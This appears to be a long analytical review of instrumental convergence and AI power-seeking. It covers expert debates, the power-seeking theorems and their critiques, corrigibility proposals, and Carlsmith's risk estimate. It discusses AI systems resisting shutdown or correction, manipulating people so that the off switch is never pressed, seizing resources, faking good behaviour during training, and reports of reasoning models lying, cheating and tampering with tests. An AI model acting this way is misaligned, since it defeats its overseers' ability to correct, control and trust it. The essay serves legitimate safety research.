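The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why people would build machines that are not aligned with human values. She accepted that alignment was an unsolved research problem but was more optimistic about it than Russell. Russell replied that people build such machines all the time, because the usual method is to give a system a fixed objective and let it optimise. One of his examples was social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and dropped time spent in the app as a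 criterion about two years before. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of a mistake.

The Facebook case supports part of what Russell and LeCun each said. It gives Russell an answer to Pinker's argument by showing that people who aren't fools can deploy a harmful objective. But the company changed the objective, and neither Russell nor LeCun suggested that the software had tried to prevent this, so the case doesn't show that systems will protect their objectives. LeCun also noted that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Systems learned in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective, so they couldn't invent new strategies for achieving it. Russell was warning about what would happen if developers kept using fixed objectives as their systems became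 more capable.

Bengio thought the disagreement was about whether people can deal with misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, whereas Russell was not willing to accept the remaining risk. LeCun said the disagreement was about how likely people are to accidentally build powerful systems with bad objectives that nobody could change. Neither description involves an innate urge to dominate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker likewise said that he and Russell probably agreed that intelligence does not by definition bring particular goals with it.

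### Crawford's narrower objection

Crawford (2023), writing on his blog *The Roots of Progress*, began by rejecting arguments he considered too weak, such as that AI is only software or that it has no will of its own. Bridges have no will either, he argued, and still collapse. He counted a system as having a goal if it can act to bring about a target state, as a thermostat does. He also accepted that AI systems exploit loopholes. One system trained to stack a red block on a blue one flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face.

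He granted that a dead robot can't fetch coffee, but denied that every plan for fetching coffee must include the robot's own security, let alone world domination. He was arguing against the extreme view that nobody can safely use advanced AI even for an errand. He thought a trained professional, and perhaps a careful layperson, could use AI safely, though reckless or malicious use might still carry unacceptable risks.

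| Critic | Innate urge to dominate | Survival is useful | Real systems would act on its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Denied | Not disputed | Denied, because people will test systems and build in safeguards |
| LeCun | Denied | Granted until the task is done | Denied, because people will add safeguards and correct objectives |
| Zador | Denied | Not disputed | Denied mainly for killing humans |
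| Rossi | Not discussed | Not disputed | Doubted, because designers can align systems with human values |
| Crawford | Set aside | Granted | Denied for the extreme forms |

Crawford looked for evidence of power-seeking and found little. In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of simulated agents played tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock away ramps that the seekers could use to climb over walls. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken this as a sign that AI systems learn that resources are useful. Crawford replied that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them, and that hiding tools from an opponent in a game is very different from seizing the world's resources for a harmless goal. He acknowledged that a more intelligent agent might plan further ahead, so he did not treat the result as strong evidence against power-seeking either.

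Crawford thought a harmless goal would lead to dangerous behaviour only under extreme pressure to optimise. He quoted Bostrom's paperclip checker, including the condition that the agent has no better option, and an Arbital example in which an AI uses the mass and energy of another star to make it slightly more likely that a button stays pressed. He objected that such plans would be a terrible return on investment and that nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that would pursue them.

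In terms of the coffee robot, Crawford expects c to be much larger than p, which is reasonable for most errands. But an agent acts on the return as measured by its own standards. Consuming a star would deprive people of something they could use, whereas an agent that cares only about a button would lose nothing by it. Crawford's argument therefore holds if developers build systems that weigh losses roughly as people do, which is why he recommends limiting the resources an AI may use and advises against giving it unbounded goals. The argument also weakens as resources become easier for a system to acquire. He still expects intelligent systems to game rules and deceive people for advantage, but he rejects the inference from such misconduct to taking over the world.

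## What the power-seeking theorems prove, 2016–2023

Russell's coffee robot example covers one goal in one small model. Between 2016 and 2023, several researchers tried to prove similar results for a wide range of goals. Most of their theorems are about what an agent would do if it always chose the best available course of action. These results are stronger than the usefulness claim, which doesn't account for what an agent must give up, but weaker than a forecast of how trained AI systems will behave.

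### Resources in a region the agent ignores

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe divided into regions. An agent assigns a utility to the state of each region and maximises the total. It can gather resources in one region and spend them in another. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, can gather more resources there than it uses, and could use the surplus to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition could change its utility. For example, if the gain is worth 5 and the region's condition could change the agent's utility by at most 3, the agent will take resources from the region. If the condition could change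 its utility by 8, the theorem doesn't apply.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as "not mathematically difficult". The condition resembles the one for the coffee robot, which should disable the human only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, and it would then move resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this with an example in which regions are strings of bits and burning one bit provides the energy to change another. In this example, an agent that values a region still rearranges nearly all of it to suit its own preferences, so people living there would be safe only if the agent wanted roughly what they want. Thorstad replies that the theorems give no reason to expect the agent's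 preferences to differ so much from those of the people living there.

### Power as average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the model that most later theorems build on. They wanted to clarify the dispute between people who expected intelligent machines to seek power and those, like LeCun and Zador, who thought this expectation came from treating machines as human.

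Like Russell, they use a Markov decision process. Theirs has a finite number of situations, or states. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of that path is:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected value. Turner and colleagues write V*(s, γ) for the value of an optimal policy from state s under reward function R.

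They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they imagine drawing many reward functions from some probability distribution and averaging how well an optimal agent could do from that state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control its starting state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum of rewards into something like a reward per step, so the result stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

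Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10. Power in this sense measures how useful a state is to an agent, on average across the goals it might have.

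### Counting permutations

The average depends on which reward functions are likely. For an agent rewarded only when it is off, being off is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most goals" that did not depend on one distribution. They took a reward function, shuffled its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counted how many of the shuffled versions favoured each option.

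Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man. The character can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possibilities:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
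| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes require it. The result is the same for any three different numbers.

Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ f₂ when, for every starting distribution of rewards, at least as many shuffled versions make f₁ larger than f₂ as make it smaller. They then prove two main results:

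- **States with more options have more power.** POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ) if the paths open from s include a copy of the paths open from s′.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, a′, γ) if the paths open after action a include a copy of those open after a′, and the agent can reach the states on these paths only by taking one of these actions now. P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is an optimal action in state s.

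A "copy" here is a set of paths that matches another once the states are relabelled. Both results hold for every discount rate, but few realistic environments contain exact copies. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of lasting outcomes. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it.

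Suppose an agent can shut down or go on to any of nine other final states, and cares only about which state it ends up in. If the ten rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best for 1 in 10 reward functions, and avoiding it is best for the rest. The proportion is the same if ten different numbers are assigned to the states in every possible order, because shutdown gets the highest number in 362,880 of the 3,628,800 assignments.

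Each of the ten states in this example is best for only 1 in 10 reward functions, so shutdown is not favored less often than any other state. Turner and colleagues observe that, by the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to stand idle forever in one particular spot in a room. Shutdown differs because the agent cannot pass through it on the way to somewhere else, so an agent that doesn't end in shutdown never enters it.

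For the same reason, the result concerns permanent shutdown. If a chess robot lets its owner switch it off for one night, it can still reach nearly all of its later states, so the counting argument gives it no general reason to resist.

### Optimal for most goals

These results go beyond the usefulness claim because they compare an action with its alternatives. An optimal agent in the ten-state example has already considered what it would give up by staying on or by shutting down. Arbital's definition of convergence has the same advantage because it also refers to the best policy.

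Turner and colleagues also prove that a useful action is not always likely to be optimal, because an action can give an agent more power and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Their counterexample is a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability only 1/3. Power measures how well an agent could do on average across reward functions, so a few reward functions under which north is much better can raise the power of the northern state, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

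Inferring "likely" from "optimal for most reward functions" requires an assumption about which reward functions real agents will have. If every shuffled version were equally probable, an observer could be 90% confident that the agent in the ten-state example would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more probable than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In most real tasks, the agent also cannot observe everything, and trained policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also assign rewards to states, and Turner has obtained a different result for preferences over whole histories of actions.

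Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. They say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Thorstad adds that they count any improvement in an agent's ability to achieve its goals as a gain in power. An agent that most wants to be off gains power in this sense by shutting itself down. The theorems therefore do not establish the catastrophic pursuit claim.

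### Shuffled values and Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about behaviour from the count. An agent acts on the values it has, and if it is uncertain about its rewards, it acts on its own probabilities for them. Its choice does not depend on what it would have done with its values shuffled. The count could still matter to an outside observer, but only if designers or circumstances could easily have produced one of the shuffled versions instead.

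He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. A person who ranks these acts as morality does puts helping first, but helping comes first in only 6 of the 24 ways to shuffle the acts' values. This doesn't mean that someone with even moderately good morals has a three-in-four chance of harming her. The number of bad options is a poor guide to what someone will do when we have reason to think their values favour the good one.

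This objection is a good reason not to treat the fraction of shuffled reward functions as a probability. It is less clearly a reason to reject the conclusion about shutdown, because designers' choices might make shutdown even less attractive than a random draw would. People build machines to fetch coffee, play chess or draw maps, and a machine whose main goal was to be off would do none of this. Turner and Tadepalli make a related point about a robotic cartographer whose owners would want it to prevent its own deactivation. But designers could try to give a machine goals that favour shutdown whenever its operators ask for it. Turner and colleagues suggest that reward functions without bad incentives to seek power may be hard to specify, but their theorems do not measure that difficulty.

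In Thorstad's Dreamland case, the same theorem gives the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large region that the agent can never leave. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, and in each it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so entering it tends to be optimal. In the ten-state example, suppose Dreamland has 90 states in which the agent could remain. There are now 99 final states, and entering Dreamland is best for 10 in 11 reward functions. The count has reversed, although the agent is no more able to affect the outside world than it was with a single shutdown state.

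Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same. An agent that wanted paperclips would place the same low value on counting one sheep as on counting ninety. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that defenders who make it can no longer count states without considering what the agent cares about. If they instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then engineers could make AI systems harmless just by teaching them about Dreamland.

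The paperclip reply is the better one, but it explains why a real system might avoid both shutdown and Dreamland by assuming something about the system's goals, and no longer by counting states. Turner and Tadepalli take a step in this direction when they analyse *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. In part of their analysis, the reward depends only on how much each kind of item is worth, and they shuffle those four values instead of the rewards for every possible screen. Adding a thousand empty rooms would not affect this count. But someone has to decide which features of the world an agent's goals are about, and the answer depends on that decision. Tarsney, who uses decision trees, also finds some truth in the convergence thesis but limits on how much it predicts.

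### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems do not choose perfectly, so a theorem about optimal policies might have nothing to do with them. Turner and Tadepalli remove that restriction. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function that engineers supply to a training process. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings in a suitable way switches its choice from the first set to the second. If each setting that leads to death has n counterparts that lead to survival, and no two settings share a counterpart, then:

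number of settings leading to survival ≥ n × number of settings leading to death

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. It could take a number from 1 to 6 and choose death only when the number is 1, so that it chooses survival for five of the six numbers. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a version of the result for a simple learning algorithm that tries different actions, estimates their rewards and picks the one that seems best.

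The result covers so many procedures partly because it doesn't require an agent to have reasons. A program that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time, but it is not pursuing survival as a means to anything. The theorem describes how often a procedure ends up in the larger set of outcomes. To infer that a system seeks power because power helps with its goals, one also has to show that it has goals and acts on them.

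Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to become stronger as training methods improve. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever values the items are given. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room when the sword is worth more than the key in the first one. Similarly, they argue that the systems of 2022 may fail to resist shutdown only because they cannot learn such complicated behaviour. They also suggest that different rewards would give an advanced system different internal goals, but they label this as speculation and note that a trained system's goal may not be the reward it was trained on.

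Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals an agent could have after training, and consider all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

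Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Because the agent has never visited the states it can reach from there, shuffling their rewards does not change how well a goal fits its training. Suppose the agent values later rewards highly enough and could keep returning to n of these states. For each goal that favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any of the n states produces a different goal that favours carrying on. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training. If n is 9, the fraction is 9 in 10, as in the earlier example.

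This result addresses the complaint that the theorems ignore designers, because it lets designers fix how the agent behaves in every state it visits during training. It still assumes that training gives the agent a goal, chosen at random from those that fit its training behaviour. Training may instead make some goals more likely than others, such as simple goals or goals that assign similar rewards to new and familiar situations. CoinRun suggests this, since the agent went to the end of the level as it had always done, rather than behaving as though the unfamiliar states had random rewards.

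Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions as subjects for future work, including that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot return to any state from its training. Their proof also requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent. If developers had trained the agent to accept shutdown in many situations, that state would be familiar, and swapping its reward with another state's could produce a goal inconsistent with the training. The proof would then fail, though the agent might still resist shutdown for other reasons.

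*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers such a reason, in an informal argument that does not depend on a random choice of goals. The paper argues that a system with harmful goals will behave well during training if it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This earns it high rewards, which strengthen the harmful goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, training might preserve a desire for power that designers were trying to remove. The argument needs separate grounds for thinking the system will acquire harmful goals in the first place.

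## Preferences about how things are done, 2018–2025

The power-seeking theorems assume that an agent cares only about which situations it ends up in. People also have process-based preferences, which are preferences about how something is done or which acts they perform. For example, a candidate who badly wants to win an election may refuse to stuff ballot boxes, even if doing so would make her win, because she objects to cheating. An agent with strong process-based preferences might recognize that power would help it and still not take it.

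### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Omohundro had argued that a self-improving system will come to behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because incoherent preferences waste resources. Yudkowsky made a similar argument, which *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) summarises as "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising the expected value of some utility function. If so, we cannot infer from an agent's coherence whether it will seek power.

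Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can range over whole histories, which are complete records of everything that happens, including the agent's own acts. One such function gives the agent a point for every step at which it does what it in fact does, and none otherwise, so its actual behaviour gets the highest possible score. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises the function that rewards exactly those twitches, even though it gathers no resources and resists nobody.

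In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) makes the same point with a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. If he cares about which pizza he ends up eating, he is wasting his money. But he may instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, and then the money buys him what he wants. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles, may likewise enjoy the trip. An observer can call either of them incoherent only by assuming that they care about the final outcome.

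Shah's argument shows that the argument from coherence to power-seeking needs a further premise, that the agent's preferences are about outcomes. It doesn't show that AI systems won't seek power. Several replies accept that the premise is needed. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* judges Shah broadly correct but finds the issue more complex than he allowed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but argues that it overlooks a connection, which is that systems usefully modelled as maximisers do look goal-directed. A utility function that rewards a robot's actual twitches only copies its behaviour, so it predicts nothing that a list of the twitches would not. Modelling a system as a maximiser is useful when a short description of what it wants predicts a great deal of what it does, as "it wants to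 checkmate you" does for a chess program.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. She argues that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, but does not guarantee it. The strength of the push presumably depends on how much an agent already cares about outcomes. For example, a customer has a reason to stop swapping pizzas if he cares somewhat about his dinner and his savings, but not if he cares only about the waiter.

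### Outcomes and histories in a two-step example

In 2021 Alexander Turner, who had led the work on the main power-seeking theorems, examined whether the theorems' counting argument applies to different kinds of utility function. It applies to coherent preferences over outcomes, but the tendency to seek power can disappear when preferences are over histories of actions and observations.

Suppose a robot walks into either a storeroom or a control room, then presses a left or a right button. In the control room, the left button turns a lamp red and the right button turns it green. In the storeroom, the buttons do nothing and the lamp stays dark. If the robot's goal depends only on the lamp, there are three possible outcomes, and the control room offers two of them. Of all the goals that can be made by reassigning the same values among the three outcomes, two thirds favor the control room.

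Now let the robot's goal rank everything it does and sees:

| First act | Second act | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Enter storeroom | Press left | Dark |
| Enter storeroom | Press right | Dark |
| Enter control room | Press left | Red |
| Enter control room | Press right | Green |

Two of the four histories begin in each room, so each room is the better choice for half of the goals. The control room still gives the robot more influence over the lamp, but it no longer gives the robot more histories to choose from, because the robot can press left or right in either room. If the robot presses a button ten times, 1,024 histories begin in each room, and each room is still the better choice for half of the goals.

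The same reasoning applies to shutdown if a switched-off machine is, oddly, modelled as still choosing actions that have no effect. If the machine instead performs no further acts, shutdown leads to one history and staying on leads to two, so staying on is again best for two-thirds of goals. The result depends on what the modeller chooses to count, as it does in Thorstad's Dreamland.

The result also depends on whether the histories include the robot's acts or only what it sees. After ten presses in the storeroom, the robot can have seen only one sequence, ten dark lamps. In the control room it could have seen any of 1,024 sequences of red and green. If the robot ranks all these sequences at random, the control room is best in 1,024 cases out of 1,025, compared with two in three when only the final colour matters. This may be what a commenter on Byrnes's essay had in mind when recalling that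 Turner had found more power-seeking for preferences over trajectories than for preferences over states. Caring about the course of events can therefore strengthen convergence, though in this example caring about its own acts removes it.

The even odds apply to a robot whose goals are an arbitrary ranking of button presses, and nobody would build one. A goal that a designer might want, such as a green lamp, belongs to a small and unusual group of these rankings, and it favours the control room. Turner's result is therefore a poor forecast of what real systems will do, but it shows that the theorems' conclusion comes partly from their assumption about what goals are about.

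### Wanting people to stay in control

Byrnes put the distinction to practical use. An agent with preferences over future states judges a plan by the state of the world when the plan is finished, or long afterwards. An agent with any other kind of preference can base its choice on something else, such as what happens while the plan is carried out.

Byrnes was interested in corrigibility. He calls an AI corrigible if it doesn't try to stop people from shutting it off or changing its goals, repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and doesn't try to talk anyone into pressing it. Researchers had looked for a utility function that would produce all of this behaviour but had not found one. Byrnes suspects that no utility function purely over future states could do it. An AI that wants people to *end up* in control could take power from them now and hand it back much later, whereas an AI that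 wants people to *remain* in control could not.

His proposal is an AI that wants two things. It scores each plan for how many paperclips the universe will ultimately contain and for how well the plan fits the idea that people remain in control, then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. With invented scores out of 10:

| Plan | Paperclips | People remain in control | Equal weights | Paperclips weighted 80% |
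|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Run a factory | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

With equal weights, the AI runs a factory. It still plans ahead and makes paperclips, so an AI can care about outcomes without caring only about them. But once paperclips count for more than 62.5% of the total, the AI takes over the world. A critic in the comments asked whether a weight heavy enough to keep the AI safe would also make it useless.

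Another commenter pointed out a problem with the preferences. Byrnes had suggested that an AI might rank three possibilities, from best to worst: nobody presses the off switch, somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and somebody presses it and the AI stays on. An AI with this ranking would turn off when told to, but it would also have a reason to manipulate people into never telling it to. Reversing the order of the first two would instead give it a reason to get the switch pressed. People want the switch to work *if* they choose to press it, which is hard to express as a ranking of what actually happens.

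Byrnes said he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, not offering a finished plan. He left open how an AI would learn the idea of people remaining in control, and what it would do in strange situations where the idea breaks down.

### Prohibitions, aversions and approved procedures

Whether a process-based preference would keep an AI from seizing power depends on the form the preference takes. An absolute prohibition rules out an act no matter what the agent could gain by it. If an AI would never disable a person, it won't do so to avoid being switched off, however much more coffee it could fetch by staying on. But almost anything an agent does carries some tiny risk of harming somebody. A prohibition on every such risk would leave the agent unable to act, and a prohibition that allows small risks has to specify how small they must be.

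A prohibition may also cover too little. A commenter on Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 2*, pointed out that an AI with a rule against committing murder itself need not build a successor with the same rule. The commenter compared this to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels it may be happy for another person to pick them up, and might want to be rid of the feeling if it got in the way. But an AI that wants more people to stay alive has a reason to make its successors want that too. Byrnes replied that some preferences fall in between. The wish that people remain in control throughout is about the world rather than about who does what, so an AI would have reason to pass it on. Yet it concerns more than the distant future, so it need not produce every convergent subgoal at full strength.

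An AI with a finite aversion to an action will still take that action if it stands to gain enough. Russell's coffee robot, given a small penalty for disabling the human, would still disable him if the risk of being switched off were large enough. Suppose an AI dislikes seizing power as much as it dislikes losing 1,000 paperclips. It would not seize a company to make 500 more, but it would seize the world's factories to make a billion more. Such an aversion protects people best when the AI has little to gain, but the catastrophic pursuit claim is about cases where it might gain an enormous amount.

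Agents whose utility has a ceiling are an exception. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 to an AI and the worst is worth 0, then an aversion of 2 to seizing power works like a prohibition, since no gain can exceed 1. Uncertainty weakens this prohibition. If the AI thinks there is only a 40% chance that its plan amounts to seizing power, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, and a gain of 0.9 would outweigh it.

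An agent might instead prefer to follow an approved procedure. A chess program that searches only legal moves never considers breaking into another computer for more processing power, however much that would improve its play. An AI that wanted to take whatever step its overseers approve would be restrained in a similar way, though it might be able to think of unapproved steps.

The agent's incentives then depend on exactly what it wants. If it wants to take the approved step now, it has no reason to resist shutdown, since it violates no procedure while switched off. If it wants as much approved work as possible to take place, it has a preference about outcomes, which gives it a reason to stay on and perhaps to influence the people who give approval. Byrnes raised a similar worry about language models in a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up*. Training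 a model to be helpful, harmless and honest may also give it a preference about the future, namely to remain so. He expects instrumental convergence to follow from that preference unless other concerns override it.

### Would training leave these preferences in place?

Yudkowsky has called corrigibility "anti-natural". Byrnes interprets him as expecting that powerful AI systems will, at least by default, care only about future states. Byrnes added a note after a reader told him that this misrepresents Yudkowsky. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers three reasons someone might expect AI systems to be like this.

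Byrnes accepts that an AI system that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about leaving people in control, but he denies that the first system must therefore win a competition between them. The mathematician John von Neumann did not care only about outcomes, and Byrnes is confident that an AI equivalent to a million sped-up copies of him could prevent any rival AI from being built. This argument works only if the AI with mixed preferences reaches that level of capability before its rivals. In a long contest between systems of similar power, caring only about outcomes could still be a decisive advantage.

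Competition might also happen within a single AI, if it reflected on its preferences and discarded those that got in the way of its goals. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated. He argues that people who expect it tend to imagine a process-based preference as a rule that the AI obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes, whereas someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her intelligence to be one. A commenter replied that even an enthusiastic agent will look for ways to satisfy all its preferences at once, and that what an onlooker calls a loophole will seem to the agent like a clever solution. Friendship is also a favourable example for Byrnes, because a good friend cares about what happens to her friend as well as about her own behaviour.

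The argument from training seems the hardest to answer. If developers reward an AI for getting results, they select for systems that plan to get results. Someone who scored the restaurant customer on his dinner and the money he had left would soon train him to stop swapping. This reply accepts Shah's logical point and supplies the premise he said was missing, a reason to expect the agent to care about outcomes. Shah had treated what people will build as a separate, empirical question.

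Byrnes finds this argument "real and scary" for the kind of AI he expects, which would learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks human brains do. But how widely it applies depends on what the training rewards. Most humans come to care about fairness and obeying norms, so he thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, although nobody yet knows how to write one.

He was less worried about the language models of 2025, because he thought they owed most of their abilities to imitating human writing and had picked up human scruples in the same way. He saw the danger in the later stage of training that rewards a model for reaching answers a computer can check, because it favours success by any means. He pointed to reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated much more than their predecessors, though he noted that some of the training tasks contained bugs that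 rewarded cheating.

Developers could instead reward the process. Suppose a coding system is rewarded for passing a set of tests. It gains by tampering with them if nobody notices. If an overseer scores each step when the system takes it, and later success adds nothing to the score, the system gains by tampering only if the overseer approves of it, so the restraint depends on the overseer's judgement. Byrnes doubts that spot checks would work for a system that keeps learning on the job. If an AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a start-up, a supervisor can't assess one of its decisions without learning much of what it has learned. And if overseers approve of steps because of the results they expect, a system trained on their approval may still learn to seek resources whenever they think resources would help.

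### If an aversion to power is as likely as an attraction

These arguments all assume something about how developers will train AI systems. Tarsney considers the case without such an assumption. He grants that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when power would serve its other goals. No goal could then be absolutely convergent, because nobody could be certain that a random agent would choose more power. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities balance, so it isn't clear that they undermine weak or strict convergence.

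Let b be the value to an agent of the outcomes that more power would bring, and let a be the value it places on the act of seeking power, which is negative if it dislikes the act. The agent seeks power if a + b is greater than zero. Suppose b is 1 and a is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. The agent then seeks power whenever a is above −1, which has a probability of 75%. If a can fall anywhere between −10 and 10, the probability drops to 55%. Random agents are still more likely than not to seek power, as strict convergence requires, but an observer can predict less from the usefulness of the act when agents have stronger feelings about it. Tarsney accepts that convergence has less predictive power for such agents and leaves a full treatment to future work.

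Turner's robot is an extreme case because its goals rank every history of acts and observations at random. Its preferences give no separate weight to the lamp's colour, so the odds fall to exactly 50%, which is enough for weak convergence but not for strict. Tarsney's suggestion that strict convergence survives therefore holds only if agents care at least somewhat about outcomes for their own sake.

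It also requires the ignorance he assumes. Developers who train a system to dislike seizing power are trying to make aversion more likely than attraction, and if they succeed, that counts against the pursuit claim. Training that rewards results however they are achieved could have the opposite effect.

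## How much each premise of a risk argument needs, 2021–2023

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs more than instrumental convergence. People must also build and release capable systems, and those systems must succeed in taking power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides such an argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Readers can use these probabilities to calculate how much of the estimated risk depends on the pursuit claim.

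All six premises are about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Convergence claim it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them, at a feasible cost | 65% | None |
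| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Pursuit claim |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Pursuit claim |
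| Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Pursuit claim, on a very large scale |
| Catastrophe: this destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had | 95% | None |

The product of the probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith uses the usefulness claim as a reason to believe the premises about what AI systems will do, but no premise relies on it alone.

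### Building systems that can plan

The possibility premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems must also plan in pursuit of objectives and be able to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if they gained more computing power or stopped someone from turning them off. The Go program AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it models only the board.

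Whether power would be useful to such a system doesn't depend on whether anyone can build it. But Carlsmith chose the definition so that the usefulness of power would be relevant to the system's behaviour. A system that fits the definition can recognise that more resources would help it, but this is only part of what an argument needs to show that the system would pursue them.

The incentives premise is about what is useful to people. Running a company or a laboratory seems to require planning and a broad understanding of the world, so people will pay for systems that have both. Carlsmith also counts cases in which planning systems are the cheapest way to get something else. If flammable wood were the only material for tables, people who wanted tables would have an incentive to make flammable ones. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, or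 systems that don't really plan, could do most such tasks.

### "Other things equal"

Carlsmith's argument uses instrumental convergence in its alignment premise. His version of the thesis applies to systems that already have faulty objectives. If such a system plans strategically to achieve its objective, we should expect it "in general and by default" to seek power in unintended ways too. He argues that power is useful almost by definition, so the system will have "incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power".

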